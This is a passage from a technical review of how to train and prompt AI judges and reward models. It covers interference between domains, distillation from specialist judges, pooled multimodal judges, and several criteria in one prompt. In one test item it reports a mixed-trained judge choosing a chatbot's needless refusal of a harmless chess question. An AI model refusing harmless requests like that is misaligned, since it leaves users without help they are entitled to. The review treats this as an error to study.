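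Accuracy on mathematics fell by 2.46 points when code was added to the training mixture and by another 1.34 when safety was added. The total loss of 3.80 points amounts to 17 of the 447 test items. Accuracy on safety fell by 3.92 points over the first two stages, but the judge had not yet trained on safety, so that drop shows poor transfer to a held-out task rather than damage to something the judge had learned from labels.

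The gains are larger. Training on mathematics alone raised accuracy on code by 4.78 points, and each later stage raised it further. Some of the early gain on code may come from practice in writing critiques and verdicts in the required format. The judge trained on everything beat the untrained model by 10.27 points on safety, 6.04 on mathematics and 7.01 on code. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports transfer in the other direction, from code to mathematics. Further training of an existing reward model on code alone raised its accuracy from 73.6% to 76.9% on code and from 75.0% to 79.9% on mathematics.

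One of the drops on RewardBench also disappears in a wider set of tests. These are averages over four benchmarks per domain:

| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.91 | 73.70 | 62.93 |
| Mathematics | 56.25 | 83.87 | 68.57 |
| Mathematics and code | 55.73 | 84.71 | 70.50 |
| All three | 75.15 | 81.76 | 71.75 |
| Separate specialists | 76.38 | 86.91 | 74.05 |

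Here, adding code slightly improved mathematics. Adding safety still cost about 3 points on mathematics, so this is the better-supported case of interference.

### How the specialists teach one student

Su and colleagues' remedy is to train a specialist for each domain and then use all three to teach a single judge, the student. Weight merging also begins with specialists, but it averages their parameters, whereas here the student learns from their predictions. The method has five steps:

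1. **Train the specialists.** Reinforcement learning on one domain at a time produces three judges, all from the same base model. Their parameters then stay fixed.
2. **Let the student write.** The student starts from the base model and writes eight judgments for each pair of answers, each with a critique and a verdict.
3. **Score every token.** A token is a word or part of a word. The specialist for the pair's domain reads the student's judgment and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
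4. **Rebalance the domains.** Tokens from domains with short judgments receive more weight.
5. **Give the specialists written criteria.** Each specialist sees a list of instructions for its domain, which the student does not see.

The feedback on a token in step 3 is

a = log q − log p

where q is the specialist's probability for the token and p is the student's. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the feedback is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, it is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. Under mixed reinforcement learning, the whole judgment receives one reward that depends almost entirely on the verdict, so a sound critique and a careless one count the same if both end in the right choice.

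Step 4 is necessary because the training averages over tokens. Mathematics produced 63.28% of the tokens, code 21.96% and safety 14.76%, although each domain supplied a third of the pairs. To give the domains equal influence, the program weights each token by its domain's target share of the tokens divided by the domain's actual share. These overall figures would give weights of 0.53 for mathematics, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety, but the program recalculates the weights for each small batch.

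The criteria in step 5 address the conflict between helpfulness and safety. The specialist's safety list states that refusing a harmless request is "a genuine failure" and that a supposed refusal can still contain dangerous details. In one test item, a user asks for the best way of "destroying my opponent in chess". One chatbot refuses and lectures about sportsmanship, and the other advises controlling the center and attacking decisively. The judge from mixed reinforcement learning chose the refusal, while the distilled student chose the chess advice.

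Each pair goes to only one specialist, even if it involves two domains. If a requested program could also help a criminal, the student might learn to check whether the code works but not whether it is safe to provide. The student also learns its specialists' mistakes. The method requires access to the specialists' token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

### Results against mixed training and the specialists

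Su and colleagues tested the method on two 7-billion-parameter base models. The table gives average accuracy on 16 tests. The specialists' figure comes from testing each one only on its own domain.

| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.31 | 63.08 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 71.45 | 72.72 |
| Distilled student | 75.41 | 76.06 |
| Separate specialists | 77.41 | 75.11 |

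The student beat mixed reinforcement learning by 3.96 points on Qwen and 3.34 on DeepSeek, which are relative gains of 5.55% and 4.60%. Both methods used the same preference pairs, but the student took more compute because it also required three specialists.

The "teacher-surpassing" effect that Su and colleagues highlight appeared, on average, with only one of the two base models. The DeepSeek student scored 0.95 points above its specialists, and the Qwen student scored 2.00 points below. In the four-benchmark averages, the DeepSeek student's advantage came entirely from safety, where it led by 2.22 points. It trailed by 0.89 points on mathematics and 0.20 on code.

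Mixed reinforcement learning trailed the specialists by 5.96 points on Qwen and 2.39 on DeepSeek, so its average transfer was negative in both cases. The results on the largest safety test, with 7,064 items, show how much this can depend on the base model:

| Judge | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.38 | 63.46 |
| Safety specialist | 78.95 | 66.19 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 72.18 | 67.33 |
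| Distilled student | 73.85 | 72.18 |

With Qwen, both methods of building a single judge produced one that was worse at safety than the untrained model. The safety specialist did not get worse, so the other domains or the way of combining them probably caused the decline. With DeepSeek, the same data made the single judges better than the specialist.

### Whether conflicting gradients explain the losses

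Su and colleagues explain the seesaw effect with the first-order formula given earlier, in which a training step on one task raises another task's loss if their gradients point in opposing directions. They infer this conflict from falling scores and never measure the gradients, but scores could fall for other reasons. For example, if each training run had the same number of steps, the judge trained on three domains would have had less training in mathematics than the judge trained on mathematics alone. A direct test would calculate the inner products of the gradients during training and check whether they predict which domains lose accuracy.

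Some of the gap between mixed training and the specialists exists without any mixing. The mathematics specialist averaged 86.91% on its domain, while a judge listed under mixed reinforcement learning averaged 83.87%, even though both were trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics data alone. Su and colleagues don't explain this difference, which accounts for 3.04 of the 5.15 points by which the full mixture trails the specialist. The other 2.11 points appeared after code and safety data were added.

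Using specialists as teachers doesn't remove the possible conflict either. The specialists are trained separately, but the student learns all three domains at once, and its loss is still a weighted sum over domains. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) makes the general point that, in distillation from several teachers, sending each example to the right teacher does not coordinate the updates that different domains make to the same parameters.

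### Denser feedback, separate domains and rebalancing

The distilled student differs from the mixed judge in several ways at once. It gets feedback on every token, learns from specialists trained separately, gives the domains equal weight and benefits from written criteria. The runs with one, two and three domains help to separate these effects. The table shows the student's lead over reinforcement learning on the same data, in points, using the four-benchmark averages:

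| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.11 | +0.23 | +0.34 |
| Mathematics and code | +2.27 | +2.28 | +1.03 |
| All three | +3.45 | +4.26 | +2.10 |

With one domain, there is nothing to separate or rebalance, and feedback on every token brought almost no improvement. The lead grew as domains were added, so denser feedback alone is unlikely to explain the result, though it may help more when the judge has several domains to learn. This evidence is limited because the student trained only on mathematics fell 2.81 points short of its own teacher, which suggests that the run may not have gone well.

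Su and colleagues also removed two parts of the method in turn, using the DeepSeek model and 12 of the tests:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 79.49 |
| Without rebalancing | 77.55 |
| Without written criteria | 77.79 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 76.22 |

Without rebalancing, accuracy fell by 3.43 points on code and 2.48 on safety, and barely changed on mathematics. This is expected, since most of the tokens come from mathematics. But most of the loss on code comes from one small test, where the judge got 7 fewer of 73 items right. On the largest code test, with 8,866 items, accuracy was 0.15 points higher without rebalancing.

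The written criteria raised average accuracy by 1.70 points. They also lengthened the average judgment from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens, so some of the gain may come from more checking rather than the content of the criteria.

The full method scores 3.27 points higher than mixed reinforcement learning on these tests. Removing rebalancing lowers its score by 1.94 points and removing the criteria lowers it by 1.70, a total of 3.64. If the two effects add up, a student without either would be slightly worse than the mixed judge. Su and colleagues did not train such a student or give the mixed judge rebalancing or written criteria, so their experiments don't show whether learning from separate specialists is better than mixed reinforcement learning when both have the same aids.

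An experiment on models that solve problems, instead of judging answers, does include the plain version. Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, taught a model with 3 billion parameters mathematics, code and instruction following. They report these average scores:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| One student, plain distillation from three specialists | 28.05 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 28.96 |
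| One student, distillation with balancing and other corrections | 31.24 |
| Three students, one per domain | 31.55 |

Plain distillation did worse than mixed reinforcement learning, even though the right specialist gave feedback on every token. Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to an uneven division of the training signal among the domains, and they found little sign that disagreement between the specialists was the main problem. Differences in answer length contributed to the imbalance. Instruction following supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens that affected training, because its answers are short. The student also learned the domains at different speeds, and some of the feedback was out of date because the student had changed in the meantime. Gao and colleagues' corrections address all three problems, so balancing by length was only part of the improvement.

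Token-level feedback is also supposed to improve the critique itself, but a correct verdict can still rest on faulty reasoning. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, a program should return the product of a number's odd digits. The distilled student's critique was right that one version returns 0 instead of 1 for the number 1, but wrong that the same program works for 11, where it fails for the same reason.

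### Performance outside the training domains

On ordinary chat, which was not among the three domains, Su and colleagues' student scored 60.98%, the untrained model 59.43% and the mixed judge 58.14%. On creative writing, the student beat the mixed judge by 5.30 points when picking the best of several texts, but scored lower when comparing two, at 64.96% against 67.72%.

Distillation may preserve more of the base model's abilities because it changes the parameters less. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* that distillation changed the parameters of problem-solving models less, on average, than reinforcement learning did. On mathematics competitions harder than most of the training problems, accuracy fell 11.18 points below the base model's after distillation from several specialists and 15.73 points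 below it after mixed reinforcement learning.

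## Imitation and reinforcement learning compared: a judge of images

Pooling raised average accuracy in HEAP, where the judges learned directly from labels, but lowered it for the judges of Su and colleagues, which learned by reinforcement. The training method could explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different models, tasks and data. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues at Meta varied pooling and the training method separately. Starting from one base model, they trained specialists and a pooled judge by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the correct label, and trained another set by reinforcement learning.

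Their judges assess images, sometimes together with a text, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges of text.

### Six tasks and two ways of training

All six tasks have two possible labels, such as yes and no:

- **AGIN (three tasks).** Chen, Sun and colleagues collected these AI-generated images in *Exploring the Naturalness of AI-Generated Images* (2023). The judge decides whether an image looks natural, whether it is technically good (not blurry, for example) and whether it is rational, meaning that the scene makes sense.
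- **SeeTRUE and ImageReward (one task each).** The judge decides whether a description matches an image.
- **UnsafeBench (one task).** The judge decides whether an image contains unsafe content, such as violence or hate symbols. It also receives the image's category, description and source.

The specialists had between 4,839 and 7,298 training examples each, and the pooled judge had all 33,553. The base model was Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has 30 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues trained every judge until its results on validation data stopped improving.

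The supervised judges answer with a single word. The reinforcement-learned judges write out their reasoning first and then give a label. Their reward is

R = (1 − α) R_accuracy + α R_format

where R_accuracy is 1 for a correct verdict, R_format is 1 for an answer in the required form, and each is otherwise 0. With α = 0.1, for example, a wrong verdict in the right form earns 0.1 and a correct one earns 1. The judge writes 20 judgments for each training example, and training favors those that earn more than the group's average.

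Only the judges trained with reinforcement learning reason before they answer, so the two methods differ in more than the training signal. Supervised training on written reasoning would separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training signal, but Wu and colleagues did not try it.

### Pooling helped only the supervised judges

The table shows macro-F1 for each task. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, and each change is the pooled judge's score minus the specialist's.

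| Task | Untrained | Supervised: specialist | Pooled | Change | RL: specialist | Pooled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 67.99 | 78.64 | 81.75 | +3.11 | 80.50 | 81.63 | +1.13 |
| Technical quality | 63.24 | 77.04 | 81.22 | +4.18 | 80.77 | 81.37 | +0.60 |
| Rationality | 64.77 | 78.08 | 81.31 | +3.23 | 82.71 | 81.58 | −1.13 |
| SeeTRUE | 80.01 | 80.41 | 82.32 | +1.91 | 83.41 | 83.67 | +0.26 |
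| ImageReward | 55.07 | 64.95 | 63.34 | −1.61 | 65.07 | 64.97 | −0.10 |
| UnsafeBench | 72.78 | 90.28 | 89.49 | −0.79 | 86.92 | 85.22 | −1.70 |
| Average | 67.31 | 78.23 | 79.91 | +1.67 | 79.90 | 79.74 | −0.16 |

Pooling raised the average by 1.7 points under supervised training, with gains on four tasks and losses on two. Under reinforcement learning, pooling lowered the average by 0.2 points, with gains on three tasks and losses on three.

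Wu and colleagues' averages don't support their claim that their pooled reinforcement-learned judge, MT-RL-Judge, owes its performance to the "synergy between unified multi-task exposure and RL-driven reasoning". Over the supervised specialists' average, pooling alone added 1.7 points, reinforcement learning alone also added 1.7, and the two together added 1.5. Synergy would mean that the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains. The paper also says that MT-RL-Judge "consistently achieves the best overall performance", although it was best on only two of the six tasks and its average is slightly below that of the reinforcement-learned specialists.

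MT-RL-Judge's weakest result is on UnsafeBench, where the supervised specialist leads by 5.06 points. Wu and colleagues suspect that the specialist memorized patterns shared by the training and test images. This is plausible because an image's category and source may help predict its label. When UnsafeBench is left out of the average, MT-RL-Judge scores highest at 78.6, just ahead of the specialists trained with reinforcement learning at 78.5.

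Pooling may have helped the supervised judges because their specialists were weaker. On the three AGIN tasks, the supervised specialists scored between 77 and 79, while every other trained judge scored between 80.5 and 82.7. In HEAP, too, pooling tended to help mainly where the specialist was weak. Another possible cause is that the specialists and the pooled judge used the same learning rate, which may have suited the pooled judge's longer training better. With batches of 256 examples, the pooled judge makes about 131 parameter updates in each pass over its data, while an AGIN specialist makes about 19.

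Wu and colleagues report one figure per judge and task, without error ranges. Under reinforcement learning, the gain of 1.13 points on naturalness corresponds to about seven of the 605 test images, and most of the other changes are smaller. The safest reading is that pooling made little difference under reinforcement learning.

Supervised pooling raised the score on SeeTRUE and lowered it on ImageReward, even though the instructions for both tasks contain the same question (whether the text accurately describes the image) and the same criteria. The annotators may have applied different standards, since about 46% of SeeTRUE's training pairs are labeled "no", compared with 27% of ImageReward's. The untrained model scored 80.01 on SeeTRUE and 55.07 on ImageReward, which also suggests that ImageReward's labels depend on more than a literal match.

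### Three tasks with the same images

The three AGIN tasks account for the entire average gain from supervised pooling. They gained 3.5 points on average, while the other three tasks lost 0.2. The AGIN tasks are also far from independent, because Chen and colleagues had 30 people rate the same 6,049 images from 1 to 5 on all three criteria, and each task's training, validation and test sets add up to 6,049.

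The ratings overlap heavily as well. Chen and colleagues found that a weighted sum approximates an image's naturalness:

naturalness ≈ 0.145 × technical quality + 0.769 × rationality

The result has a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the actual naturalness ratings, so a judge that has learned an image's labels for technical quality and rationality has strong evidence about the image's naturalness.

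This would be a serious leak if Wu and colleagues had split the images separately for each task. With random splits, a naturalness test image would have a 96% chance of appearing in the training data for at least one of the other two criteria. The paper does not describe the split, but its label counts suggest that the three tasks share one:

| Criterion | "No" labels in training | "No" labels in validation and test |
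|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 50.4% | 48.3% |
| Technical quality | 29.4% | 26.0% |
| Rationality | 34.1% | 30.6% |

A single split that happened to put slightly better images in the validation and test sets would explain all three differences. Separate splits would explain them only if all were skewed the same way by chance. If the split was shared, the gain is probably genuine, but it comes largely from having three related labels for every training image, so it is weak evidence that unrelated tasks, such as safety and image quality, help each other.

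### A format absent from training

Wu and colleagues also tested the pooled judges on MJ-Bench, where the judge has to choose the better of two images. The questions, about safety and whether an image matches a text, were familiar from training, but every training example had contained only one image. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Judge | Match with text | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.41 | 73.07 |
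| Supervised, pooled | 55.82 | 49.40 |
| Reinforcement-learned, pooled | 60.59 | 82.23 |

The supervised judge scored almost 24 points lower on safety than the untrained model, even though training had raised its score on single images from UnsafeBench to 89.49. Training on six tasks did not prepare it for a change of format, perhaps because all six required a one-word verdict on one image. It may have failed to give a usable choice rather than misjudged which image was safer. The judge trained with reinforcement learning gained 9 points on safety but only about 1 on matching.

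These results favor reinforcement learning with written reasoning over imitation of one-word labels. They don't measure the benefit of pooling, because Wu and colleagues ran no specialist on MJ-Bench. A judge trained by reinforcement learning on UnsafeBench alone might have done just as well on safety. Developers who know they will need both formats can also train on both, as with the joint judges of single answers and pairs described earlier.

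### Mixed charts, tables and drawings

A purely supervised judge gives further evidence that pooling can help under imitation. *Visual-ERM* describes a judge that compares an original chart, table or vector drawing with a copy that a model has made by writing code. It lists the differences and rates how serious each one is. GPT-5-mini wrote the training labels, and the base model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, has 8 billion parameters. The table shows strict F1 for the listed differences:

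| Training data | Charts | Tables | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Charts | 40.1 | 17.2 | 11.3 |
| Tables | 17.1 | 53.6 | 14.1 |
| Drawings | 16.4 | 11.4 | 26.4 |
| All three | 39.9 | 56.4 | 28.3 |

The pooled judge scored 0.2 points lower than the matching specialist on charts, but 2.8 points higher on tables and 1.9 higher on drawings, an average gain of 1.5. The correlation between the judge's severity ratings and the reference ratings also rose, from 0.58 to 0.61 for charts, from 0.69 to 0.75 for tables and from 0.57 to 0.60 for drawings.

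The benefit looks much larger in the paper's overall averages, which are 42.1 for the pooled judge and 17.5 to 31.7 for the specialists. But those averages include each specialist's results on kinds of image it had never trained on. They show that one pooled judge is better than one specialist used for everything, not that pooling improves on three specialists each used for its own task.

The specialists trained on 104,000, 125,000 and 111,000 examples, while the pooled judge trained on all 340,000. If every judge made the three passes the paper describes, the pooled one trained about three times as long. The target labels were the same, so the comparison is fair for a developer who already has all three datasets. But it can't show whether an equal number of extra table examples would have helped the table judge more than the charts and drawings did.

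*Visual-ERM* also used the judges as reward models to train a model that converts pictures of tables into text. That model's average score was 76.8 before this training, 78.6 after training with the table specialist and 79.5 after training with the pooled judge. The pooled judge produced the better model on six of seven measures, so its advantage carried over to use as a reward model, at least for tables.

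### One reward model for text, images and video

The case for training one judge across several kinds of media is intuitive. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge that understands images better should also evaluate generated images better, and that judging images should help it judge video frames. They report substantial mutual benefits.

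*Omni-Reward* allows a closer comparison with specialists, though not for images and video separately. Its developers trained one judge on text answers, one on answers to questions about images, one on generated images and videos together, and one on everything. All four started from the model MiniCPM-o-2.6 and learned from pairwise preferences with the standard supervised loss. The table shows accuracy on the tasks for which specialists exist, first with ties as a possible answer and then without them:

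| What the judge assesses | Ties allowed: specialist | Pooled | Change | No ties: specialist | Pooled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 74.30 | 75.30 | +1.00 | 85.25 | 85.79 | +0.54 |
| Answers about images | 59.62 | 60.23 | +0.61 | 73.72 | 72.79 | −0.93 |
| Generated images | 58.93 | 58.35 | −0.58 | 67.80 | 67.12 | −0.68 |
| Generated videos | 64.84 | 64.08 | −0.76 | 73.61 | 72.75 | −0.86 |

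With ties, the average change is +0.1 points, and each change amounts to only three or four test pairs. Without ties, accuracy fell on three of the four tasks, and the average change is −0.5 points. Pooling made almost no difference on tasks that had their own specialist. As with *Visual-ERM*, the judges trained on different amounts of data, with about 74,000, 161,000 and 82,000 pairs for the specialists and 317,000 for the pooled judge.

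Pooling helped more across the full range of tasks. On the benchmark's nine tasks, the pooled judge averaged 65.36% accuracy with ties, and the specialists averaged between 57.13% and 58.84%. Training only on generated images and videos lowered accuracy on text answers from the untrained model's 61.39% to 52.28%, a drop the pooled judge avoided. The pooled judge also did slightly better than the best specialist on four of the five tasks that had no training data, including answers about audio and generated 3D objects, but did worse on the fifth, image editing.

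Including training pairs that state the criterion also improved accuracy. The benchmark gives a criterion for each pair, but only about 69,000 of the training pairs had one. When the developers left those out, average accuracy over the nine tasks fell from 65.36% to 58.67%, still well above the untrained model's 46.67%. Accuracy on text answers fell from 75.30% to 54.92%, below the untrained model's.

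A specialist model's poor results outside its own task can easily be mistaken for evidence that tasks benefit each other. *UniPercept* (2025) describes a model trained partly by reinforcement learning to rate images and answer questions about their quality. Versions trained on only one of these tasks did poorly on the other. These results mainly reflect the missing training, though the paper concludes that the two tasks benefit each other. In a comparison of different kinds of image assessment, the model trained on them together beat the specialists on only some tasks.

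### From images to text

Pooling can have a different cost when the same task comes as an image instead of as text. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, built two versions of a set of interactive tasks for AI agents. One showed the agent pictures, and the other described the same observations in words. In each version, they compared agents trained on single tasks with one agent trained on the whole set:

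| Version | Separate training | Mixed training | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 70.4 | 69.5 | 1.3% |
| Images | 48.4 | 43.2 | 10.7% |

The tasks followed the same rules in both versions, so conflicting rules can't explain the larger loss with images. Zhu and colleagues also found more extreme relationships between the tasks' gradients in the image version, including several strongly opposed pairs. The agents often failed to read the state of the task from a picture, and the text version removed this difficulty.

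These agents act rather than judge, so their results may not carry over to judges. If they did, pooling would do less harm with text than with images, and Meta's result under reinforcement learning would overstate the harm to text judges. But Su and colleagues' text judges fell much further behind their specialists under mixed reinforcement learning than Meta's judge of images did.

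## Interference without shared training: several criteria in one prompt

Criteria can interfere with each other even if no one has trained a model on any of them. Developers often put several criteria in one prompt to save model calls, and the judge then rates the text on all of them in one answer. The prompt's wording has to serve every criterion, and the judge's verdict on one can affect its verdict on the next.

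### Rewriting a judge's prompt from its errors

A developer who has human ratings can use them to improve a judge's instructions and leave its parameters alone. In automatic prompt optimization, other language models do the rewriting. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, repeat four stages:

1. The judge, Qwen3-8B, scores a batch of texts with the current prompt.
2. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, compares the scores with human ratings and describes the errors.
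3. The larger model condenses these critiques into advice on how to change the instructions.
4. It rewrites the instructions to follow the advice.

The advice takes the place of the gradient in ordinary training, since it indicates which way to change the prompt.

Darshan and Divekar tested the method on SummEval's four criteria, with 160 summaries for optimization and 480 for testing. The starting instruction for every criterion was just "Rate from 1 to 5", and the judge gave scores without explanations. In one setup, each criterion had its own prompt and optimization run. In the other four, all the criteria shared a prompt, and the larger model handled them separately or jointly at each stage. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with expert ratings for the starting prompt and the best of 12 steps, averaged over three runs. The filter rejects any new prompt that raises the average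 error on 100 validation examples.

| Prompt | Critique | Advice | Rewriting | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per criterion | Separate | Separate | Separate | 0.274 → 0.305 | 0.269 → 0.284 |
| Shared | Separate | Separate | Separate | 0.284 → 0.284 | 0.283 → 0.283 |
| Shared | Separate | Separate | Joint | 0.289 → 0.289 | 0.283 → 0.291 |
| Shared | Separate | Joint | Joint | 0.282 → 0.282 | 0.282 → 0.282 |
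| Shared | Joint | Joint | Joint | 0.285 → 0.296 | 0.287 → 0.287 |

Six of the ten configurations never improved on the starting prompt at any step, and all six used a shared prompt. Some rewriting made the prompt much worse. With joint rewriting and no filter, the correlation fell from 0.283 to 0.184 by the seventh step.

The successes are small, and choosing the best of 12 steps by its test result inflates them. Before any optimization, the shared prompt scored slightly higher than the separate ones, so asking for four scores at once did no harm while the instructions were short. The best result with separate prompts, 0.305, is 0.031 above its starting point but only 0.016 above the best shared starting prompt.

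### How specific the advice was

Darshan and Divekar blame the failures partly on diluted advice. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate from 1 to 10 how closely each piece of advice focused on a given criterion. The average was 9.0 when the larger model wrote advice for one criterion at a time and 3.7 when it wrote advice for all four together. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the advice, the averages were 8.8 and 4.2. The rewriting followed the advice closely in every setup, with average ratings between 7.8 and 8.8.

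Part of this drop follows from the rating scale, which gives low scores to advice that mostly concerns other criteria. Joint advice with four equally precise sections would score low on each criterion, because three quarters of it concerns the others. Specificity also didn't predict which setups improved. Two of the shared-prompt setups had advice rated about 9 and gained almost nothing. The fully joint setup had some of the least specific advice but the largest gain of any shared prompt, though that gain was not statistically significant.

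### Why numerical remedies don't apply

When gradients are vectors, a developer can remove the conflict between them by calculation. Yu and colleagues' gradient surgery does this by projection. If the inner product of the gradients for tasks e and d is negative, it replaces g_e with

g_e − (⟨g_e, g_d⟩ / ‖g_d‖²) g_d

With g_e = (1, 0) and g_d = (−1, 1), the inner product is −1 and the new gradient is (0.5, 0.5). The new gradient's inner product with g_d is zero, so by the first-order formula given earlier, a small step against the new gradient no longer raises the loss on task d. Other methods search for a weighted average of the gradients that lowers every loss.

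Written advice has no length, angle or inner product, so one piece of advice cannot be projected against another. Darshan and Divekar give the example of "make the coherence rubric more specific" and "simplify the fluency criteria". A language model can try to reconcile two such pieces of advice, as it does in the joint setups, but the compromise may still harm one or both criteria. Converting the advice to vectors might make projection possible, but Darshan and Divekar did not try this.

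### Good instructions that do worse together

Diluted advice can't explain why a shared prompt failed to improve even with separate advice for each criterion. To investigate, Darshan and Divekar took the instruction that had worked best for each criterion in the separate runs and combined the four in one prompt:

| Instructions | Fluency | Relevance | Coherence | Consistency | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
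| Generic, shared prompt | 0.366 | 0.208 | 0.308 | 0.256 | 0.285 |
| Optimized, separate prompts | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.338 | 0.363 | 0.305 |
| Best optimized, combined | 0.303 | 0.257 | 0.215 | 0.105 | 0.220 |

The combined prompt did worse than the generic one, and the correlation for consistency fell to less than a third of its value with separate prompts. Five other combinations, which used different selection rules or runs without the filter, averaged between 0.120 and 0.232. No parameters changed in any of these tests, so the losses come entirely from combining the instructions.

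Darshan and Divekar suspect that long instructions draw the judge's attention away from short ones. The fluency instruction had grown to about 800 words, while the relevance instruction still had about four. If the instructions had those lengths in this combination, the explanation doesn't fit, because relevance was the only criterion that improved and fluency got worse. Long instructions may instead confuse a model with 8 billion parameters.

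### Verdicts that depend on the rest of the list

A judge's verdicts can also shift when the instructions for a criterion stay the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studies judges that check a chatbot's answer against a list of criteria, which the paper calls rubrics. Let M(c, R)[r] be the verdict on criterion r when judge M sees conversation c and list R. A judge free of interference satisfies

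M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

for any two lists R and R′ that contain r. Rubric interference is any departure from this rule. The paper tests for it by comparing verdicts from one-criterion prompts with those from the full list, by comparing shorter and longer lists, by changing the order, and by adding criteria from unrelated conversations.

In one example, Qwen3-14B rated the factuality of an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 when it judged only factuality. When it also judged comprehension and readability, its factuality rating fell to 2 and its comprehension rating rose from 3 to 4.

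On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both modes for 88.7% of the criteria. All the verdicts matched for only 36% of the answers, mostly because each answer has several criteria. Ten independent verdicts that each match 88.7% of the time would all match in 30% of cases. Interference was greater on ResearchQA, which scores answers to scientific questions from 0 to 4. There, 72.0% of Qwen3-32B's scores matched, and the average difference between the modes grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

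The paper reports that repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation explains little of this. But it also describes a setting in which the model always picks the most probable next token, which makes repeated runs agree almost automatically. A harmless rewording of the prompt would be a better baseline.

### Training a judge to match its own separate verdicts

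The paper's remedy, called SARA, needs no human labels. The judge writes one evaluation covering all the criteria, with an analysis of each. A slowly updated copy of the judge then reads each analysis with only that criterion in its prompt and calculates the probability that it would have written each token. Training moves the judge's probabilities toward the copy's. This resembles Su and colleagues' distillation, except that the teacher is the same judge with a shorter prompt. An additional loss preserves the format of the answer. During training, the program also shuffles the list of criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones.

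The table shows the effect on HealthBench, in percent:

| Judge | Same verdict in both modes | Agreement with GPT-4.1, separate | Agreement with GPT-4.1, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9 → 87.4 | 72.9 → 70.6 | 77.3 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 → 90.3 | 80.1 → 80.6 | 79.5 → 80.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7 → 88.1 | 83.0 → 82.3 | 81.5 → 81.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3 → 83.0 | 70.2 → 70.0 | 72.6 → 75.5 |

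Three of the four judges became more consistent, and the gains were larger on ResearchQA, where Qwen3-8B's rate of matching verdicts rose from 77.4% to 91.4%. More consistent verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, though. Qwen3-8B agreed less with GPT-4.1 even as it became more consistent. Before training, both 8-billion-parameter judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often in joint calls than in separate ones. The paper acknowledges that separate verdicts can be wrong and that related criteria may provide useful context. Its comparison with GPT-4.1 doesn't show whether joint or separate calls are closer to human judgment.

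### Joint calls that agree better with people

The multilingual benchmark *PRIMEAPE* does include human labels, and judges matched them better when one call covered all the criteria. Twelve prompted judges compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, either in one call or in five. Each setup was tested with and without a written rationale before each verdict. Separate calls lowered average macro-F1 by 0.2 points without rationales and by 3.0 points with them, and all twelve judges did worse in the latter case.

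Rationales raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points in joint calls and lowered it by 1.5 in separate ones. The gain came from three weak judges that often failed to give a readable verdict. They improved by 7.0 points, partly because more of their verdicts were readable, while six of the other nine judges declined. Better formatting may therefore explain some of the 3.0-point gap between the effects of rationales in joint and separate calls.

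Rationales were also about twice as long in separate calls, averaging 65.3 tokens against 32.9. A judge that writes at length about one criterion may find a difference where people saw none, though *PRIMEAPE* doesn't test this explanation. Annotators rated 72.4% of pairs equal on truthfulness, the criterion on which adding rationales to separate calls lowered macro-F1 the most, by 4.6 points.

Two features of the design favor joint calls. The researchers chose the prompt for each language by its results in joint calls, then adapted it for separate ones. A single annotator also labeled each pair on all five criteria in one sitting. An annotator who prefers one answer overall may carry that preference from criterion to criterion, and a judge in a joint call could do the same and match the labels for that reason. The annotator preferred different answers on different criteria in only 10.2% of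 pairs.

### Whether the designs explain the difference

The results on rubric interference and those in *PRIMEAPE* are compatible, because verdicts can change often without becoming less accurate overall. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured both changes on the same data. Three prompted judges gave 5,003 verdicts each, once with one criterion per call and once with all of them together, on texts that people had rated. The last row covers every dataset except ELLIPSE, a set of learners' essays:

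| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that differ between modes | 24.3% | 11.6% | 22.6% |
| Verdicts that differ when a joint call is repeated | 13.8% | 7.4% | 12.1% |
| Change in accuracy from joint calls, in points | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| The same without ELLIPSE | −0.5 | −0.7 | +1.2 |

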